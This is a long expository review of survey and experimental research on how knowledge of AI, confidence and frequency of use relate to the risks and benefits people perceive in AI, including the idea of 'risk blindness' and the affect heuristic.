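# How knowledge of AI and confidence in it shape the risks and benefits people see

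## What the studies measure, and when a low risk rating is a mistake

Researchers who study public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use surveys. They ask people how risky and how useful AI is, then look for traits that go with high or low ratings. Knowledge is one likely trait. Someone who understands how a chatbot produces its text might see dangers that other people miss, or might have lost fears that rested on a misunderstanding. People who know a technology well may also overlook or play down what can go wrong with it, a possibility some researchers call "risk blindness". Confidence is a separate trait, because people can feel sure they understand AI when they understand little of it.

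The studies' findings conflict partly because of differences in measurement. "Knowledge" can be an exam score in one paper and the answer to a single question about how well informed people feel in another.

### Knowledge, confidence and use

Objective knowledge is what a person can show on a test with right and wrong answers. In *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults*, Jagemann, Baudisch and colleagues (2026) gave 300 people a test of 31 multiple-choice questions. One question was "What makes AI intelligent?" The right choice out of four was that AI acts rationally to achieve a particular goal as well as possible, and one of the wrong choices was that AI can walk and talk. Participants got 41% of the questions right on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

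The same participants also rated their own knowledge by marking, from 1 to 6, how far they agreed with the statement "I have a solid understanding of artificial intelligence". The two measures were barely related, with a correlation of 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Answers to a single survey question are noisy, and noise lowers correlations, but self-rated knowledge still correlated at 0.61 with technology affinity, a liking for trying out new technical systems. In this sample, people who claimed to understand AI were mainly people who enjoy technology.

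Confidence is how sure a person is that their own answers, judgments or skills are right, so researchers can check it against results. *Are You Sure?* (2026) studied people working with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Before the task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were in identifying potential AI issues. The researchers then recorded who noticed anything odd during the task and who could correctly describe the problem. They asked about trust in the AI separately, which was right because a person can distrust AI systems and still be very sure of catching their errors.

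Frequency of use is the easiest thing to ask about. A typical question is "How often do you use tools such as ChatGPT?", with answers from "never" to "daily". Researchers sometimes treat heavy use as a sign of knowledge. This is risky because someone can learn to phrase requests through daily practice without learning anything about how the system was trained to answer them.

The term "AI literacy" covers several of these. It means the ability to understand, use and evaluate AI, but some researchers measure it with a test and others ask people to describe their own ability. Jagemann and colleagues used both methods and called both results "AI literacy".

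### How people rate risk and benefit

Perceived risk is how likely or how bad a person judges the harms of AI to be. Studies usually measure it by averaging answers to several questions. *LLMs for health* (2026), a study of health chatbots, asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with ten statements about possible harms, such as that the chatbot "could leak private information". The researchers averaged the ten answers into one score, so someone who is very worried about privacy and relaxed about everything else can get the same score as someone who is mildly uneasy about all ten harms.

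Risk ratings also depend on how the question is worded. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), participants rated their concern about twelve named kinds of AI risk and then the risk of ten concrete applications, because earlier research had found that people judge a concrete case differently from an abstract description. They also rated their willingness to adopt each application. People can be receptive to AI, meaning willing to use it, and still consider it risky, just as many people drive cars they consider dangerous.

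Surveys normally measure perceived benefit, or how useful or valuable a person judges AI to be, on its own scale, but some combine it with perceived risk. The American respondents in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) rated their concerns on a seven-point scale, but also answered a single question on whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks or the reverse. That question measures the balance of opinion, but it cannot distinguish a person who sees great promise and great danger in AI from one who sees little of either.

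Psychologists' standard explanation of why people see something as risky has two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, and is associated above all with Paul Slovic and his article *Perception of risk* (1987). Dread covers how severe, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic a hazard seems. Unfamiliarity, which the literature calls "unknown risk", covers how new the hazard is, how delayed its effects are, and how poorly the people exposed to it or scientists understand it. In early surveys, people rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on all the undesirable qualities.

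Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this scheme to generative AI and six other digital hazards. They asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate the overall risk of each hazard from 1 to 7. The workers also rated dread by placing each hazard between opposites such as controllable and uncontrollable, common and terrifying, or non-fatal and fatal, and rated unfamiliarity with pairs such as familiar and new, or known and unknown to experts. Generative AI was the most unfamiliar of the seven, at 4.50, with social media sharing next at 3.56. Yet its overall risk rating of 3.94 was the second lowest, far below the 6.34 for theft of online passwords. Workers who found generative AI more dreadful also tended to rate it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but how unfamiliar they found it was almost unrelated to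 their risk rating (−0.05).

The result does not support the idea that people fear AI because it is strange to them. But it is weaker evidence about personal knowledge than it might seem, because a worker who marks generative AI as "unknown to experts" is describing the hazard and may know a good deal about it.

### Why liking a technology lowers its perceived risk

People tend to rate things they consider risky as less beneficial. They see vaccines and X-rays as useful and safe, for example, and cigarettes and food additives as useless and dangerous. But in reality risk and benefit probably go together, as Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) pointed out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. Societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain are mostly good for something.

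Finucane and colleagues explained this with the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing by the good or bad feeling (the "affect") it calls up. When asked about the risk of nuclear power, a person relies on that feeling instead of going through the evidence, and does the same when asked about its benefits. A good feeling therefore leads the person to rate the risk as low and the benefit as high.

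They tested the idea in two experiments. In the first, 54 students rated 23 activities and technologies, some of them with about five seconds for each rating. Time pressure leaves little room for analysis, so it should strengthen the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit. The average correlation within a person's ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. In the second, students rated technologies before and after reading a short text. After a text about the good safety record of nuclear power, readers lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention any advantages. Across all the texts and technologies, only half of the attempts to shift a rating worked as intended, and in those cases the other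 rating moved the predicted way 45% of the time.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the text experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The inverse link held, except that reading that a technology had little benefit did not make people think it riskier. They also warned that neither experiment with texts proves that feeling causes the link. A reader could instead reason that an industry with a good safety record is probably well run and therefore probably provides benefits. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, had some Swedish adults rate only the risks of 64 activities and others only the benefits. The correlation between the average ratings was −0.86, compared with −0.85 for people who rated both, so the pattern is not a side effect of answering both questions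 in one sitting. Its strength varied between individuals, along with their scores on a test of cognitive reflection, the ability to catch and override a wrong first intuition.

Anything that makes people like AI more, such as working in the industry or saving an afternoon with a chatbot, could lower their risk ratings even if they learn nothing about the risks.

The very strong correlations need careful reading, however, because Skagerlund and colleagues compared activities with each other, such as skydiving with chess, while surveys on AI compare people's opinions of one technology. Finucane and colleagues also compared people's opinions of the same item and found a much weaker relationship. Among students who could take their time, the correlation between risk and benefit ratings averaged only −0.12, and for nuclear power plants it was −0.07. With correlations this weak, many people could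 see both high risks and high benefits in the same technology.

Ding, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Risk Reduction*, used face-to-face interviews with 10,294 adults across 31 Chinese provinces. Their main analysis excluded people who answered "do not know" to key questions, which left 6,617. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, six statements about the benefits of AI and eight about its risks, such as job losses and privacy violations. The averages were 4.97 for benefit and 4.50 for risk, both above the midpoint of 4.

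The researchers also divided trust in automated technology into parts. One part, which they call "trusting stance", is a general openness to engaging with such technology. People with more of it rated both benefit and risk higher, but a one-step rise in openness went with a rise of only 0.02 steps in the benefit rating and 0.07 in the risk rating. AI literacy, measured with four self-report questions, also went with higher ratings of both, and much more strongly (0.40 for benefit and 0.17 for risk). People who believed more strongly that automated systems mean well gave slightly higher benefit ratings and clearly lower risk ratings (−0.20).

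People who saw more risk were slightly more willing to accept AI, with a correlation of 0.11. *Beyond Risk Reduction* offers several explanations. People who engage with AI may notice both its good and bad sides, or the benefits they expect may outweigh their worries. In a country that is adopting AI fast and with official backing, people may also see risk as a normal part of progress. Another explanation is that some respondents agree with any statement they are given, which raises all their scores. But a habit of agreeing would not produce the link between good intentions and lower risk, so it is unlikely to be the full explanation. The results also leave out more than a third of the people interviewed, and those who answered "do not know" were probably among the least familiar with AI.

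Still, the survey is decent evidence that people can be open to AI, or feel they understand it, without ignoring its risks. It cannot show whether the respondents judged those risks accurately.

### Blindness or good calibration

A low risk rating is a mistake only if the actual risk is higher, but most surveys collect ratings without any measure of actual risk to compare them with. In the chapters that follow, a low rating therefore counts as blindness only if it falls below some benchmark of actual risk, such as a count of errors or a planted fault that people could have caught. Otherwise the rating may be well calibrated, meaning that it matches the facts.

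In an invented example, Maria and Tom both use a chatbot at work and rate the risk of doing so as 2 out of 7. When a researcher asks what the 2 means as a number, both estimate that perhaps two answers in a hundred would mislead them badly enough to matter. The researcher then checks the last hundred answers each of them relied on. Maria mostly has the chatbot tidy up her emails, and two of her answers contained a serious error. Tom asks it about tax rules, and fifteen of his did. Maria estimated her risk correctly, but Tom's risk is more than seven times his estimate, so it is fair to call him "blind" to it.

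Suppose both of them do well on a test of AI knowledge. An ordinary survey couldn't tell them apart, because it would record both as knowledgeable people who see little risk. Suppose also that a third person, Priya, does badly on the test, uses the chatbot exactly as Maria does, and rates the risk a 6 because she expects twenty bad answers in a hundred. Priya makes the largest error of the three, by overestimating the risk. Yet the data would look like evidence of risk blindness, because the people who know more about AI see less risk.

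The example depends on translating a rating into a number, which most studies do not do. Nobody knows what frequency of harm a 2 out of 7 stands for, and two people may use the scale differently. The example also concerns personal risk, which differs between people. *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, a paper on the tendency to think oneself safer than others, points out that any individual may know of something that puts them at more or less risk than the average person. Differences in personal risk cannot justify different answers to a question about society as a whole. Everyone is then estimating the same risk, so people who give very different estimates cannot all be well calibrated.

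Mistaken risk ratings are sometimes easier to detect in a group than in an individual. Carbone and colleagues asked workers to rate their risk of cyber threats compared with people of the same age and IT expertise, from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). If people compare themselves with their equals, the ratings should average near zero. The average was −1.12 among IT employees, who rated their own expertise higher, and −0.56 among the others. The sample may have been unusually careful, but it is hard to believe that nearly everyone in it was. These averages still don't show whether any particular worker was mistaken.

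Benchmarks vary a lot in quality. Planted faults are among the best, though they only cover the faults somebody thought to plant. Records of past harm go out of date quickly when the technology changes every few months. No such record exists for catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a civilisation.

### What a correlation leaves open

A survey might find that people who score higher on a test of AI knowledge see less risk in AI. Learning about AI may have calmed them, but the same result would appear if their attitudes came first. People who like AI read about it and try it out, so they learn more, while people who find it sinister stay away and learn little.

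Knowledge and low perceived risk may also occur together because a third factor affects both. In the German sample of Jagemann and colleagues, test scores were higher among men, better educated people and people with higher incomes, and lower among older people. If men also worried less about technology in general, for reasons unrelated to understanding it, knowledge and low perceived risk would occur together even if neither affected the other. Researchers can adjust only for factors they measured, such as gender, age or income.

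These processes can also happen at the same time and offset each other. Worry may lead people to study AI. If learning then calms them somewhat, the correlation between knowledge and worry could be near zero even though learning reduced their worry.

Asking the same people again a year later helps to establish what came first, but an experiment gives better evidence of cause. Finucane and colleagues randomly assigned students to read different texts, which made it unlikely that the groups differed in anything else that mattered, so they could credit the text with the change in ratings. The equivalent for knowledge would be to teach a randomly chosen half of a group about AI and then compare the two halves. If the taught half saw less risk, the teaching would be the cause, but one would still need a benchmark to know whether the students had lost a misplaced fear or a justified one.

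## The German studies behind the idea of risk blindness

Research on risk blindness about AI goes back to the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, that studies how people learn with digital media. In October 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, it began a project on how people perceive the risks of AI. In the project description, *Psychological determinants of risk perception about Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers expected laypeople to be cautious and to reject opportunities that AI offers, because they know little about AI and feel uncertain about it. They expected experts to be more inclined to believe that the risks are controllable, and thought experts might also have a motive to play them down, presumably because their careers depend on AI.

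The researchers planned to study behaviour as well as opinions, for example whether a person accepts or rejects an AI system's judgment. They also wanted to test ways to make the risks more tangible, such as showing people the data traffic while they use a system. From these tests they hoped to develop measures that prevent "risk-blindness". At that stage, they suspected that experts were blind to the risks but had not yet shown it.

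### The two articles of 2023

Researchers at the institute and the University of Tübingen published two articles on the subject in 2023. In *An artificial intelligence perspective*, Said, Potinteu and colleagues (2023) examined how knowledge and confidence shape the risks and benefits people see in AI. Their results are reported here from two later papers. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* describes a series of studies in Germany in which people with more knowledge of AI saw lower risks and more benefits. *The Influence of Medical and AI Knowledge on Risk and Benefit Perceptions*, a conference study by Said, Schumacher and Huff, who belong to the same group, sums up earlier research on AI knowledge by saying that people who knew more saw less risk "even though risks and benefits were balanced". Neither account covers confidence, the other trait in the article's title.

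The remark about balance probably means that participants judged AI applications whose risks and benefits the researchers had matched. If so, the knowledgeable participants judged balanced material favourably, which hints at bias. But it doesn't prove that they were blind to risk, because researchers can balance a text without knowing how likely each outcome is. If a text lists three dangers and three advantages of an AI system, a reader who understands the system may correctly see that two of the dangers are far-fetched, and so rate the risk lower than a reader who takes all three seriously.

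Many researchers would expect informed people's low ratings of AI's risks to be accurate. *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners* describes the "knowledge deficit model", a much-criticised idea that people who know more facts about a technology judge its risks and benefits more accurately. Applied to AI, it implies that informed people see less risk because knowledge removes irrational fears. The German result fits this model and risk blindness equally well. To distinguish between them, researchers have to test whether people recognise risks when they meet them. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* did this, and found that students in AI-related fields reported more awareness of risk but recognised less of it in concrete scenarios.

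The second article, *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?* (Schwesig, Brich and colleagues, 2023), shares four of its five authors with the first and examines how people's perception of AI relates to their use of it. It reports two online experiments, one with 246 people and one with 495, the larger sample chosen to be representative for age and gender. Risk and opportunity were treated as a combined "risk-opportunity perception", and leaning towards opportunity correlated with a higher probability of using AI. In an exploratory analysis, willingness to use AI also depended on whether it was for medicine, transport, media or psychology.

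Risk blindness can do harm only if a low risk rating changes what people do, and Schwesig and colleagues found some evidence that it might. However, their main result is a correlation, even though the work is described as "experiments", and they called for research on cause and effect. They also combined perceived risk and benefit in one measure, so it is hard to tell whether people want to use AI because they see little danger in it or because they expect a lot from it. Ding and colleagues measured the two separately in a large Chinese survey and found that people who saw more risk were slightly more willing to accept AI.

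Both articles appeared within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and many participants who rated AI in medicine or transport were probably judging something they had only heard about. People who were informed about AI in 2023 also knew weaker systems, with different faults from today's. The articles are good evidence of opinion at the time, and they started a line of research, but the same people might give different ratings now.

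### Medical experts and AI experts

The conference study by Said, Schumacher and Huff tested whether the kind of expertise a person has matters. They asked 750 people about the risks and benefits of AI applications in medicine: 544 laypeople, 129 current or former students of AI, 66 medical experts and 11 AI experts.

People with more AI knowledge again saw lower risk and higher benefit, and so did people who merely said they knew a lot about AI. People who had medical expertise, or said they had it, saw more risk. This may be because a radiologist can know little about how a neural network learns but a great deal about what happens to a patient after someone misreads a scan. If so, the effect of knowledge on perceived risk depends on whether people know about the technology or the work it is supposed to do. Another possible explanation is that doctors feel threatened by a technology that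 could take over part of their work, which gives them a motive to find it dangerous.

The AI experts didn't fit the Tübingen hypothesis very well. They rated the benefits of medical AI significantly lower than the students and laypeople did, which is unexpected if they had a motive to promote the technology. But there were only eleven experts. If individual ratings typically lie about one scale point from the average, the average of eleven people has a margin of error of roughly two-thirds of a point in each direction. A few unusually sceptical experts could have produced much of the difference.

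Laypeople and students made up 90% of the sample, so the link between AI knowledge and low perceived risk mostly describes better- and worse-informed members of these two groups. With so few experts, the study could hardly test the project's original suspicion about them.

### Knowledge and benefit in the Zurich study

In *Choosing human over AI doctors?* (2023), Kerstan, Bienefeld and Grote of ETH Zurich surveyed 378 people to find out why some prefer AI to physicians. The participants were all US citizens, according to *Exploring bounded rationality in human-AI decision-making*, the thesis that includes the study. The researchers considered knowledge about AI and two forms of trust in AI compared with physicians as possible influences. Explicit trust is formed deliberately, while implicit trust is an automatic association that may differ from what the person would say.

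The researchers analysed the answers with a path model, a set of equations that divides the relationship between two variables into separate routes. People who know more about AI might prefer it because they expect more benefit, because they expect less harm, or both. For knowledge, only the route through benefit was statistically significant. For implicit trust, only the route through risk was significant, and for explicit trust, both routes were.

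This casts some doubt on the idea of risk blindness. For knowledge to affect preference through perceived risk, it must change perceived risk, and perceived risk must change preference. Perceived risk evidently did change preference, because implicit trust affected preference through it. Knowledge therefore probably had little effect on perceived risk, although the Tübingen researchers had reported such an effect. Kerstan and colleagues suggested that feelings drive people's sense of risk more than their sense of benefit, which may depend more on reflection. If so, learning about AI would mainly show people what it is good for and leave their worries much as they were.

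The Zurich study doesn't refute the German finding, because a route that wasn't significant in a sample of 378 may still exist. The two studies also took place in different places, and German results may not hold elsewhere. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* covered 64 studies and found that the research focuses on Asia and North America.

One Asian sample showed the opposite link between knowledge and perceived risk. *Knowledge, Attitude, Benefits, Risks, Barriers, Professional Impact, and Preparedness of Nursing Students* (Alrasheeday, ALhawsawi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey of 320 students at a Saudi university. Students with higher knowledge scores saw more benefit in AI (a correlation of 0.22) and also more risk (0.15). But the knowledge score came from seven yes-or-no items that gave a point for each "correct or affirmative"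 answer, and the students rated benefits and risks by answering yes, no or neutral. Students who tend to answer yes would score higher on all three measures, which could account for correlations this small. The researchers also urged caution about the knowledge measure.

### Familiarity

If people who know more about AI do see less risk in it, the simplest of several possible explanations is familiarity. A person who has used a system a hundred times without harm stops thinking of it as dangerous. On this account, informed people are calmer because they have had more contact with AI, not because of what they know about it.

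In *Adopting AI* (2023), a study of support for AI in the United States, Horowitz and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with AI and also tested them with factual questions about it. People who reported high knowledge and experience were more supportive than those who reported low levels, by 9% for autonomous vehicles, 10% for autonomous surgery and 6% for autonomous cyber defence. Answers to the factual questions did not predict support for any of the systems. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* summarises this work as showing that "prior knowledge and experience" went with greater support for most systems, which leaves out the result for tested knowledge. The same could have happened when later authors summarised the German article, so their word "knowledge" needs some caution.

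*Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* reports an experiment that shows an even clearer difference between using AI and knowing about it. The researchers measured how much less people trust health professionals who use AI to help with a diagnosis. The drop in trust was smallest among people who used AI most often and largest among those who said they knew the most about it. One explanation the researchers offer is that people who know AI better are more aware of its limits. The analysis was exploratory and relied on self-rated knowledge.

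Both studies are about support and trust, however, and the evidence on risk ratings is weaker. Carbone and colleagues found almost no relationship between how unfamiliar Italian workers considered generative AI and how risky they thought it was. Familiarity probably helps explain who uses AI, but it's less clear that it explains people's fear of it.

### A feeling of control

The Tübingen researchers expected experts to see AI risks as controllable. Someone who knows that chatbots invent references can check them, and someone who knows that a company stores conversations can leave out private details. Knowledge would then lower perceived risk by making people feel they could prevent the harm. That feeling could be justified for their own use of AI, but it would be a mistake to extend it to risks that no individual can control, such as AI's effect on employment.

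The best test of this among these studies covered 33 hazards, from bicycles and pesticides to nuclear weapons, but not AI. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) asked 1,070 people to rate how risky each hazard was for their country, how much they knew about its risks and benefits, and whether they had as much personal control over it as they wanted. Participants were most satisfied with their control over bicycles and least satisfied with their control over nuclear weapons.

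People who felt more in control of the hazards saw less risk, with a correlation of −0.11. But people who said they knew more about the hazards felt hardly more in control of them (0.05, too small to distinguish from zero), and they saw more risk, with a correlation of 0.20. So for these hazards, self-rated knowledge can't be calming people by making them feel in control.

AI experts could still be different. An engineer who can change an AI system has some control over it, while nobody in the survey had that kind of control over nuclear weapons. Knowing how to fix a system may reassure engineers more than knowing that it can go wrong worries them. Researchers could test this by asking AI developers and equally knowledgeable outsiders how controllable they think specific risks are.

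### Motives to play risks down

Motivated judgment is harder to test because people with a stake in AI usually also know more about it. Their low risk ratings might come from the stake, the knowledge, or the enthusiasm that led them into the field.

In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 77% of the patients who described themselves as AI experts were confident that AI would improve health care, compared with 49% of all patients. This difference could arise because experts talk themselves into optimism, or because optimists are quick to call themselves experts after reading a few articles about AI.

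That possibility came up in interviews with Polish health-care professionals in *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare*. Six of the 13 sources in the interview material described people who claimed to know a lot about AI but understood it only at the level of popular science. A hospital manager described the reverse of risk blindness: "The more we know, the more critically we approach AI." According to the researchers, people with real technical familiarity see error rates and questions of liability that laypeople don't notice. In the study's survey, self-rated knowledge was unrelated to the barriers people saw to using AI. This could be because some respondents knew a lot and others only thought they did, so their answers cancelled out.

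Some researchers have assumed, contrary to those in Tübingen, that laypeople are the ones blind to AI's risks. *Employees' Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences' Transparency and Opacity* contains the hypothesis that employees who know little about AI are biased in its favour and underestimate its risks, while those who know it well rate the risks higher.

To isolate the motive, researchers would need to compare people with the same knowledge but different stakes. For example, they could ask about the same risks among engineers who own shares in an AI company and engineers of similar training who don't. None of the German or Swiss studies did this. Motivated judgment is a plausible guess about some experts, but the eleven in the conference study gave it no support.

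### Less need to rely on trust

The last explanation comes from older research on risk. In 2000, Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich proposed that people rely on trust when they lack knowledge. For example, someone who knows nothing about pesticides can't judge them directly, as a chemist could, so they consider whether the authorities that regulate pesticides are competent. They had 90 students rate 25 hazards and found that trust in the authorities was associated with lower perceived risk only when people felt they knew little about a hazard.

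If this were also true of AI, informed people would judge the technology on its merits, while everyone else would judge the companies and regulators behind it. Informed people would then seem less worried where laypeople distrust the authorities and so rate the risk high, but they could easily be more worried where laypeople trust the authorities. The explanation therefore predicts the German result only if we also assume that uninformed people distrust whoever is in charge of AI.

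Pauer and colleagues mainly set out to repeat this work with a much larger sample. They recruited students from Germany and the Netherlands and online workers from the United States, kept the original questions almost word for word, and registered their main analysis in advance. They used all 25 original hazards and added eight.

Overall, people with more trust perceived less risk, and this link was no weaker among people who felt well informed. When self-rated knowledge was low, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) in trust went with a fall of 0.15 standard deviations in perceived risk. When self-rated knowledge was high, the fall was 0.18. The difference is statistically significant and in the opposite direction to the original finding, but it is tiny, which suggests that trust matters about equally whether or not people feel informed. The pattern was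 the same when the researchers used only the original 25 hazards, and when they adjusted for age, education, gender and political views. Knowledge made no significant difference to the link between trust and perceived benefit.

Pauer and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a false positive from a small sample. Another possibility is that, since 2000, people have become able to look up almost any hazard online and may have come to prefer their own judgment to that of the authorities. The results also varied by hazard, with asteroid impacts showing the original pattern and bicycles the opposite one. AI was not on the list and could resemble either. The researchers looked for a general feature of hazards that would predict the original pattern, such as how distant a hazard feels or how often people encounter it, and found none.

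The replication did find that trust mattered slightly more to people who wanted more control over a hazard than they had, with a fall in perceived risk of 0.13 compared with 0.10 for those who felt more in control. This result was exploratory. The study also measured only how much people thought they knew, and a factual test might have given a different result. Still, the replication removes most of the support for the idea that knowledge frees people from relying on trust. Someone who feels well informed about AI and sees little risk in it may be relying on the competence of regulators just as much as someone who knows nothing about it, and if the regulators are incompetent, both will have underestimated the risk.

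## Whether trained and frequent users recognise risks in practice

These explanations don't show whether people who see little risk in AI have missed any risks. To find out, researchers have to present people with a risk and check whether they notice it. Three recent US surveys come fairly close to doing this. They covered students with AI training, self-described proficient users, and people who use chatbots every week.

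### The same risk, named and unnamed

In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Shasha Yu, Fiona Carroll and Barry Bentley surveyed 139 students and recent graduates between November 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 48 studied computer science and 68 studied data science or data analytics, in programmes that teach AI. The other 23, whom the researchers reached through fellow participants, came from fields including psychology, biology, information technology and game design, so not all of them were outsiders to technology.

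The students rated twelve named risks, including bias, job displacement and lack of transparency. The descriptions of the ten applications did not mention what might be wrong with them. The researchers had paired most of the risks with an application, such as privacy with a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits, and bias with a platform that ranks job applicants. A student who worries about privacy in general but sees nothing wrong with the assistant may be familiar with the term but less able to recognise the problem in practice.

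| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Computer science (48) | Data science or analytics (68) | Other fields (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about the twelve named risks | 3.98 | 3.69 | 3.15 |
| Risk of the ten applications | 3.14 | 2.83 | 3.11 |
| Concern about "transparency issues" | 4.10 | 3.79 | 3.22 |
| Risk of an AI tool that predicts medical conditions | 3.38 | 2.85 | 3.65 |

Both groups in AI-related fields were significantly more concerned about the named risks than the students from other fields. The three groups did not differ significantly in their concern about the ten applications (p = 0.148, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 15% of the time). Students in AI-related fields were clearly more willing to adopt the applications, however, and field of study accounted for about 13% of the variation in willingness.

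Students who can name AI's dangers see no more danger in a particular product than others do, and they are keener to use it. Yu and colleagues call this combination "risk underappreciation". They suggest that familiarity gives these students confidence and a sense of control, an explanation close to the German idea of risk blindness.

The data don't support the further claim in the article's abstract that students in AI-related fields recognised less risk in the applications. Computer science students gave the applications the highest average risk rating of the three groups, by a small margin. The two AI-related groups together averaged 2.96, compared with 3.11 for the others, but with only 23 people in the comparison group, a gap of 0.15 could easily arise by chance. The averages printed for that group's ten ratings also come to 3.01 rather than 3.11, which would reduce the gap to 0.05.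 The data do show that the extra concern about named risks did not extend to the applications.

The last two rows of the table show the pattern most clearly. Transparency is a problem in medicine because a doctor or patient may not be able to find out why a system predicted a disease. Students in AI-related fields were the most concerned about transparency as a named risk, but they saw less risk in the medical tool than the other students did. The gap of 0.80 between the data students and the others is larger than chance would usually produce, though one gap of that size among ten applications isn't very surprising. The gap of 0.27 for computer science students could easily be due to chance.

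The pattern differs for other pairs. Computer science and data students rated the risk of the smart-home assistant at 3.13 and 3.34, while students from other fields rated it at only 2.22. Computer science students also saw the most risk in personalised news feeds, which the researchers had paired with misinformation. Taken alone, these two examples would suggest that AI training makes people more alert to risk.

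### What a lower rating of a product could mean

A lower rating for the product also probably doesn't show a failure to recognise the risk. Students in general rated their concern about the named risks at 3.70 on average, and the riskiness of the applications at 2.98. One of the largest gaps was between psychological harm (3.63) and an assistant that manages tasks and routines (2.38). But the two ratings measure different things. A student can be very worried about what AI might do to the minds of children and lonely adults, for example, and still think that a program for organising her week is fairly harmless.

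The ratings also don't show which danger a student had in mind. A biology student might give the medical tool a 4 because a wrong diagnosis can kill, without thinking about transparency. A data student might give it a 3 after thinking about transparency and deciding that a doctor would check the result. Under the pairing, the biology student would count as having recognised the risk and the data student as having underappreciated it, although only the data student considered it.

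Yu and colleagues had no independent estimate of how risky each application was, so they couldn't tell which students judged the risks correctly. The trained students may have been more accurate. They might know that transparency is a serious problem in AI generally and also know which products have safeguards against it. In that case, the students from other fields may have worried too little about the general problem and too much about the medical tool.

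The difference in willingness doesn't show which of these readings is right, because the survey didn't measure how useful the students thought the applications were. In the Zurich study of preferences for AI over physicians, knowledge affected preferences mainly through the benefit people expected. If the same is true here, AI students may see the same risk as other students but accept it because they expect more in return. Perceived risk is not the only thing that affects willingness, since men and women in the survey gave almost identical risk ratings but men were somewhat more willing to adopt the applications (3.55 compared with 3.26).

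The students came mostly from one private university, and some may have volunteered because they were interested in AI. A larger comparison group would help, but it still would not show who was right.

### What users notice and what they miss

Describing what could go wrong with an application is harder than rating it, since a student can give it a 4 without having a particular problem in mind. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 people to describe what could go wrong. Their August 2025 survey used 24 short scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso, many adapted from reported incidents.

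In one scenario, you ask Waso to help plan a long weekend. It suggests a trip and remarks that you haven't been on one for months, which is true, but you haven't recently told it that. The scenario is meant to illustrate the careless collection and use of personal data. Some participants read only the request and had to imagine a failure themselves, while others also read Waso's reply and described what it might lead to.

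About 20 people saw each version. Of those who read only the request, 18 mentioned lost productivity, meaning time wasted on a poor answer. Fewer than a fifth mentioned privacy, so it was not listed as a common answer. Of those who also read the reply, 7 mentioned a lack of notice or control over how the chatbot uses personal data, so most people did not describe the problem in those terms even when they could see it.

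Across the survey, when participants had to imagine a failure, 27% of their answers mentioned hallucination, where a chatbot states something false as fact, and 28% mentioned other poor output, such as answers that sound robotic. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, or developers who collect data without permission or fail to explain what a system can't do.

Li and colleagues divided their participants into 63 non-users and 897 users. Of the users, 57% called themselves proficient and the rest counted as casual users. The survey described a proficient user as someone who uses generative AI in "advanced, efficient, and often creative ways" for complex tasks. This description doesn't include the ability to catch the AI's errors, so the label "proficient" is weak evidence that someone understands the risks.

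Most non-users had a negative opinion of both AI's abilities and its impact. Casual users were overwhelmingly positive about both, and proficient users even more so. Most users remembered a good experience with AI and no bad one. The only reported difference in the failures people noticed was that non-users brought up data collection more often. One non-user wrote that generative AI "is built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism".

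The article does not compare the three groups on which risks they named or who they thought should deal with them. Among all participants, 49% called on governments and regulators to address the harms, 47% called on AI companies, and 12% mentioned the people who use AI. When asked about AI's impact in general, 13% mentioned job losses, 12% the environment and 10% a loss of creativity or critical thinking.

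This is decent evidence for a limited kind of risk blindness. Anyone who uses a chatbot will eventually see a wrong answer, but even frequent use doesn't show where its training data came from. However, non-users may have heard about the data first and avoided AI for that reason, in which case using AI didn't make anyone less aware. Also, 63 people is a small group for drawing conclusions about non-users.

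Distinguishing between using AI and knowing about it would help here. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits.

### A partial benchmark

Li and colleagues came closer to a benchmark than Yu and colleagues did. They recruited eight people trained in responsible AI and showed each scenario to four of them. For 21 of the 24 scenarios, at least three of the four reviewers agreed with the researchers about the kind of failure shown. This check was fairly lenient, because the reviewers judged the scenarios after reading the researchers' explanation, and seven of the eight were still graduate students. Still, it makes it reasonable to say that the weekend scenario is about personal data.

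But the benchmark doesn't provide a score for each participant. A participant told only that a user wants help planning a weekend could correctly name many risks, including a bad suggestion. Someone who doesn't mention privacy may still know that companies store conversations, but think the AI is more likely to recommend a restaurant that closed last year.

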